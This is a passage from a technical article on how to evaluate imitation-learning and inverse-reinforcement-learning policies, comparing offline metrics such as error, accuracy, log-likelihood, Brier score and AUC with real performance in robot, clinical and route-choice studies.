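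Across different kinds of policy, those with lower errors tended to do worse. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. The kind with the lowest error, trained on demonstrations that included the idle moments before the person moved, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reversal comes from the error measure, which covered the next 24 steps for some policies and the next 100 for others, because errors grow further ahead.

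One comparison avoids that problem. The pretrained models SmolVLA and π0.5 both used 50 steps and had nearly equal errors of 4.98 and 5.11. SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which the SmolVLA arm never left its resting position. When the arm did move, the success rates were 71% for SmolVLA and 73% for π0.5.

The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The idle frames at the beginning even favoured policies that stayed still. After Cowling removed those frames from the training data for one kind of policy, its success rate rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70.

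A simplified example of this failure is the reverse of the corridor. Suppose a demonstrator waits a second on average before moving, and the camera records 30 frames a second. In the resting position, the most probable action is to hold still, and the demonstrator starts moving in only about one frame in 30. A greedy policy that always holds still has 100% accuracy there, even when states are weighted by how often the learner visits them, but it never starts. A policy that samples from the demonstrator's probabilities starts after about a second. KL divergence is zero for the sampling policy and infinite for the greedy one. Perfect accuracy is therefore enough for a greedy policy to match a deterministic expert, but it may not be enough when the task depends on actions the expert takes only occasionally.

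Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, found a much stronger relation in simulation. They trained 50 policies on 23 kitchen tasks, using five model sizes, 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task, and two random seeds. The rank correlation between error on held-out demonstrations and success was −0.98. Success rates ranged from 14% to 61%, each averaged over three runs of 1,150 episodes.

The correlation was weaker evidence about similar policies. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues increased the number of past observations available to the policy from five to ten. The average error fell from 0.138 to 0.132, but the success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. The drop in success is within the variation they saw between repeated runs of some policies, although it occurred with both random seeds. They also measured the error on slightly different excerpts from the demonstrations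 for each setting.

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline correlations suggest. In both, the error on held-out demonstrations tracked large differences in the amount of training data but was unreliable for choosing between policies with similar training. Cowling's comparison also included different kinds of policy, some of which failed in a way that the demonstrations couldn't show. His results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and most policies had only ten attempts.

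Neither study tests policy accuracy or KL divergence as defined here. The actions are continuous control commands, so the researchers measured distances between actions instead of comparing most likely actions or probabilities. The policies also copied actions directly, without an inferred reward or a planner. A planner that knows the dynamics can work out how to recover from a state missing from the demonstrations, if the inferred reward is sensible there. Foster and colleagues note that other researchers have proved better guarantees for long tasks when the learner knows the dynamics. Compounding errors may therefore be less severe in IRL than in these experiments.

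The problem with averaging over expert-visited states does carry over to IRL, because it depends on which states the evaluator scores, not on how the policy was learned. If a recovered reward is wrong only in states that the expert avoids, no average over expert-visited states will show the error. In a simulated IRL study, the evaluator can check for such errors by running the recovered policy and also comparing it with the expert's policy in the states it reaches.

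## What can be measured from recorded demonstrations alone

Without the expert's action probabilities, an evaluator can't compute policy accuracy or KL divergence directly, but each has a substitute. *Sampled accuracy*, which Arora and Doshi call learned behaviour accuracy, is the share of recorded actions that match the recovered policy's most probable action. *Held-out log-likelihood* is the average log-probability that the recovered policy gives to recorded actions not used for fitting. Both weight states by how often the expert visited them, and neither gives a perfectly recovered policy a perfect score.

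### The ceiling on accuracy

The best guess at a stochastic expert's next action is the most probable one, which is right with probability maxₐ π(a|s). Therefore

highest possible sampled accuracy = Σₛ w(s) maxₐ π(a|s)

For the three-state expert that policies A and B imitate, this ceiling is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.51)/3 = 67%. A favours the same action as the expert in every state, so it reaches the ceiling. B favours the expert's less likely action in the 51/49 state, so it scores (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.49)/3 = 66.3%.

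When the evaluator knew the expert's policy, the same mismatch lowered B's accuracy by 33 percentage points. On recorded actions it lowers accuracy by 0.67 points, because each mismatch reduces sampled accuracy only by the difference between the expert's probabilities for the two actions. This is arguably fairer to B, whose mistake is between two actions the expert takes almost equally often, but such a small drop is hard to detect.

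In the first two states, A and B are always both right or both wrong. In the last state exactly one of them is right. The difference between their scores on a single action is therefore 1 with probability 17%, −1 with probability 16.3%, and otherwise 0. Its average is 0.0067 and its standard deviation is 0.577, so after n independent actions the standard error is 0.577/√n. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

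n = (1.96 × 0.577/0.0067)² ≈ 29,000

Even with that many actions, the difference would be significant in only about half of such records. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 59,000 actions.

These figures assume that the recorded actions are independent. If 29 drivers each repeat one choice 1,000 times out of habit, their 29,000 actions contain little more information than 29 actions would. The evaluator should then calculate the standard error from differences between drivers.

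The ceiling also depends on what the recovered policy can observe. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students which of several routes they would drive between familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. The pair of places with the most disagreement had seven routes, and no route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation. The most popular choices in each situation add up to 42 of the 126 answers, so a predictor given the situation but not the student's identity can be right at most a third of the time. The same route came first or tied for first in every situation, so a predictor that always chooses it reaches the ceiling without learning anything about the effect of rush hour or snow.

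The maximum achievable accuracy would be higher if the record also identified the student, because some of the apparent randomness comes from differences between students. Ziebart and colleagues concluded that perfect prediction was impossible for a group of drivers, and aimed instead to give as much probability as possible to the routes the drivers preferred.

An evaluator can estimate the ceiling on policy accuracy if the same state occurs many times. The share of the most common action in each state overestimates this ceiling. If an expert chooses evenly between two actions, the more common action in ten visits has an average share of 62%, not 50%. The evaluator can instead find the most common action in one half of the visits and score it on the other half, which gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true ceiling. Neither method works when almost every state is unique,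 as with detailed patient histories.

### Matching treatments

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, scored recovered policies in this way. Their method, CIRL, predicts what would happen to a patient under each treatment and infers how much weight the doctor gives to each outcome, such as a smaller tumour or fewer side effects. The accuracy on N test trajectories, where trajectory i has Tᵢ steps, is

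accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ 1[aₜ = âₜ]

Here aₜ is the doctor's recorded action and âₜ is the recovered policy's choice. The formula averages within each trajectory before averaging across trajectories, so each action in a short trajectory counts more than one in a long trajectory. For example, a policy that matches none of the actions in a two-step trajectory and all of those in an 18-step trajectory scores 50%, although it matches 90% of the actions overall.

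In the simulated tests, the doctor treats with a probability that depends on the Q-value, while the recovered policies are greedy, so their maximum accuracy is below 100%. The reward results include a row for the expert, but the accuracy results don't. A row comparing the expert's most probable action with its sampled actions would have shown this maximum.

Sampled accuracy was still a good guide to which method was best. Bica and colleagues tested five methods on six simulated doctors with different reward weights and discount factors. For every doctor, accuracy and true reward ranked the methods in the same order, with CIRL first.

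Comparing accuracies between doctors is less reliable. A competing method matched 80.4% of one doctor's actions but earned 1.30 less reward than that doctor. CIRL matched 73.2% of another doctor's actions and earned 0.55 less than that doctor. The two doctors had different reward weights, so the reward gaps aren't strictly comparable, but different accuracy ceilings could easily produce this pattern.

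CIRL matched 83.4% of decisions in the hospital records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who received antibiotics, while the other methods matched between 70.1% and 77.5%. CIRL gave the largest weights to temperature and white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines. The comparison has no baseline that always predicts the more common decision, so part of the match rate may reflect how often clinicians made that decision, as it may in Chang and colleagues' hypotension study.

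### Log-likelihood and its unknown zero

With enough data, the average negative log-probability a learned policy assigns to the recorded actions approaches the expert's entropy plus the KL divergence, by the same identity that links KL to maximum-likelihood fitting. The entropy is the same for every method tested on the same demonstrations, so this score ranks methods in the same order as KL, and the difference between two methods' scores estimates the difference between their KL divergences.

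The three-state expert has an average entropy of 0.564 nats. Adding a policy's mean KL divergence to this gives its expected negative log-likelihood per action, which is 2.28 nats for A (KL 1.717) and 0.56 for B (KL 0.0003). By the same standard of 1.96 standard errors, about 12 recorded actions are enough to distinguish A from B by log-likelihood, compared with 29,000 by sampled accuracy, although the normal approximation is rough for such a small sample. So few actions are enough because A assigns a probability of 0.001 to actions that the expert often takes, and each of those actions adds 6.9 nats to A's total.

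The table compares A and B with the expert's own policy and with a coin toss. It also includes two other scores that studies often report for recorded actions.

| Score | Expert's own policy | A | B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | 67% | 67% | 66.3% | 50% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.564 | 2.280 | 0.564 | 0.693 |
| Brier score | 0.193 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

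Log-likelihood shows which method is closer to the expert but not how far away either one is, because an evaluator who has only the recorded demonstrations can't see the first column. B's score of 0.564 is almost perfect for this expert. If the expert always took the same action in each state, the same score would mean that the recovered policy typically gave that action a probability of only 57%.

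When states repeat, the evaluator can estimate the entropy from action frequencies and subtract it. The result is unreliable with few visits, because observed frequencies look more predictable than the policy that produced them. With n visits to a state, the entropy estimate is too low by about (|A| − 1)/(2n) nats, which makes the KL estimate too high by the same amount. For two actions and ten visits, the error is about 0.05 nats, which is more than the entire KL of 0.038 for the walker whose mud penalty was 0.4.

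### Calibration and ranking scores

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. If an expert takes an action with probability p and the recovered policy predicts p̂, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)²

The first term is the expert's randomness and the second is the error in the recovered policy, so the Brier score has the same structure as log-likelihood and the same unknown floor. Unlike log-likelihood, it can't exceed 1, which keeps a few very unlikely actions from dominating the average. But errors on rare actions barely change it. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time and the recovered policy gives it a probability of one in a million, the Brier score rises by 0.0001, while KL rises by 0.08.

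The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures how well a policy's predictions rank cases. It is the probability that the policy gave an action a higher probability in a randomly chosen case where the expert took it than in one where the expert didn't, with ties counting half. Multiplying all the predicted log-odds by the same positive factor leaves the AUC unchanged, so it doesn't detect errors of scale. Policy A scores 0.50, the same as random guessing, because it predicts 99.9% in every state and so doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. This assumes that the first action means the same thing in all three states. Even the expert's own policy scores only 0.70.

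*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) used KL divergence where the true policy was known and these other scores where it wasn't. Its method, INTERPOLE, describes how a doctor's beliefs about a patient change with each test result and which action the doctor tends to take under each belief. INTERPOLE doesn't infer a reward, but two of the methods in the comparison do.

In the simulations, a doctor tests a patient until ready to give a diagnosis. The measure of policy mismatch is

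Σₜ KL(true policy at step t, recovered policy at step t)

Policy mismatch has the same direction as the KL divergence used here, and averaging it over the doctor's histories gives the trajectory KL. In a second simulation, the doctor wrongly believes that the test misses fewer cases than it does. The real data come from 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study, where the decision at each visit was whether to order an MRI scan. Hüyük and colleagues note that they couldn't compute policy mismatch for these patients because nobody knows the clinicians' true policy.

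| Method | KL, accurate doctor | KL, mistaken doctor | Stopping-time error, mistaken doctor | Brier score, real patients | AUC, real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 2.14 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Direct copying | 0.0067 | 0.192 | 2.22 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Imitation with a learned model of the patient | 0.048 | 0.125 | 3.80 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| IRL with a separately learned model | 0.062 | 0.144 | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
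| IRL that learns model and reward together | 0.0021 | 0.063 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

The last method had the second-lowest KL in both simulations but the worst Brier score on real patients. Its success in simulation therefore didn't carry over to the clinicians, who may not plan the way it assumes. Predicting 50% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.25 under the usual definition for two outcomes, and neither IRL method did much better.

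INTERPOLE had the best Brier score and direct copying had the best AUC, but each led by only 0.01, with reported uncertainties of about 0.05. The measures disagreed more for the mistaken doctor, where direct copying had the highest KL divergence of the five methods but was second best at predicting when the doctor would stop testing. A policy can therefore score well on one visible consequence even when its action probabilities are wrong.

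### Matching routes and predicting them

Route choice is the best-documented case of studies reporting both matches and likelihoods for recorded behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted rewards to the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 other trips. Each model predicted the route from its start and destination.

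| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Only two of the models assign probabilities to routes, and all three measures rank those two in the same order. The maximum entropy model gave the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average as the other model did, since its average log-probability was 1.06 higher (e^1.06 ≈ 2.9). The log-probabilities are for the training trips according to the text, but for withheld trips according to the caption. Even if they are for the training trips, overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the gap, with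 22 reward features and about 1,850 training trips.

The two softmax rows use the same recovered reward. Their match rates differ only because they use different planners, and the most probable route in the softmax model isn't always the one with the highest total reward.

Two models can have the same accuracy but different log-likelihoods, as an example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. There are three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that applies a softmax to each action splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. If drivers choose evenly among the routes, any single predicted route matches a third of their trips, so both models have the same accuracy. The maximum entropy model's expected log-likelihood is higher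 by 0.057 nats per trip.

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, studied taxi trips in Shanghai. They measured partial matches by *edit distance*, the share of a route that would have to change for the prediction to match a recorded route. They also used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare how often each whole route occurred in the recorded and predicted trips. Lower values are better for both measures.

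Their version of AIRL was best on both measures, but the two measures ranked some of the other methods differently. On 749 trips to one destination, GAIL, an adversarial method that learns a policy without a reward, had a lower edit distance than direct copying (0.104 against 0.133) but a higher Jensen–Shannon distance (0.306 against 0.297). On trips to many destinations, GAIL had the higher edit distance and the lower Jensen–Shannon distance. Most of these gaps are small, and when many routes occur only once or twice, even a perfect model would have a positive Jensen–Shannon distance.

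*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which fitted rewards to millions of recorded trips, shows a larger gap between accuracy per trip and accuracy per road segment. A trip counts as matched only if the highest-reward route is identical to the one the traveller took. Car trips average about 100 road segments, so if errors were independent, a 50% match rate would be equivalent to getting each segment right 99.3% of the time.

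The next table gives results in nine cities for the study's own algorithm, which plans softly for a limited number of steps and then greedily to the destination. The rows differ in the form of the reward.

| Reward | Car trips matched | Negative log-likelihood, car | Two-wheeler trips matched | Negative log-likelihood, two-wheeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 3.93 | 49.4% | 3.63 |
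| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 | 50.0% | 3.30 |
| Separate weight for every connection | 49.3% | 26.75 | 54.1% | 8.87 |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.3% | 2.88 | 55.6% | 2.66 |

The last reward is best on both measures. The reward with a separate weight for every connection in the road network comes second on matches and last on likelihood, for both cars and two-wheelers. Overconfidence may explain this, as with policy A and the standard AIRL model in Kim and colleagues' 2026 road-crossing task. The separate weights may give almost no probability to some of the routes people took. Adding a neural network to those weights raised the match rate for cars by only one percentage point but lowered the negative log-likelihood by almost 24 nats.

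The study also fitted each form of reward with two older algorithms, one that uses soft planning over the whole planning horizon and one that uses it for a single step. For cars, match rate and likelihood ranked the three algorithms in the same order under every form of reward. The same was true for two-wheelers, with one exception that involved a difference of 0.001 nats. The two measures therefore agreed on the best algorithm and disagreed mainly about one kind of reward.

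Google Maps shows travellers the highest-reward route, so the match rate is more relevant for that purpose. The likelihood would matter for estimating how many drivers will use a particular road.

The study's worldwide model shows why likelihoods from different datasets aren't comparable. Its match rate for cars was 49.6%, close to the 50.3% in the nine cities, but its negative log-likelihood was 8.19, compared with 2.88 in the nine cities. The recovered probabilities may be worse worldwide, or drivers elsewhere may be harder to predict, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone.

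Small differences in match rate were hard to confirm even with 360,000 test trips. The best model led the next algorithm by 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The study calls both gains significant, but neither meets the usual 5% threshold. Its test treats the two models' results as independent, although both predicted the same trips, and the study notes that this makes the p-values conservative. A paired test would count only the trips that one model matched and the other didn't. If those were 10% of all trips, the lead for cars would be more than four standard errors instead of about two.
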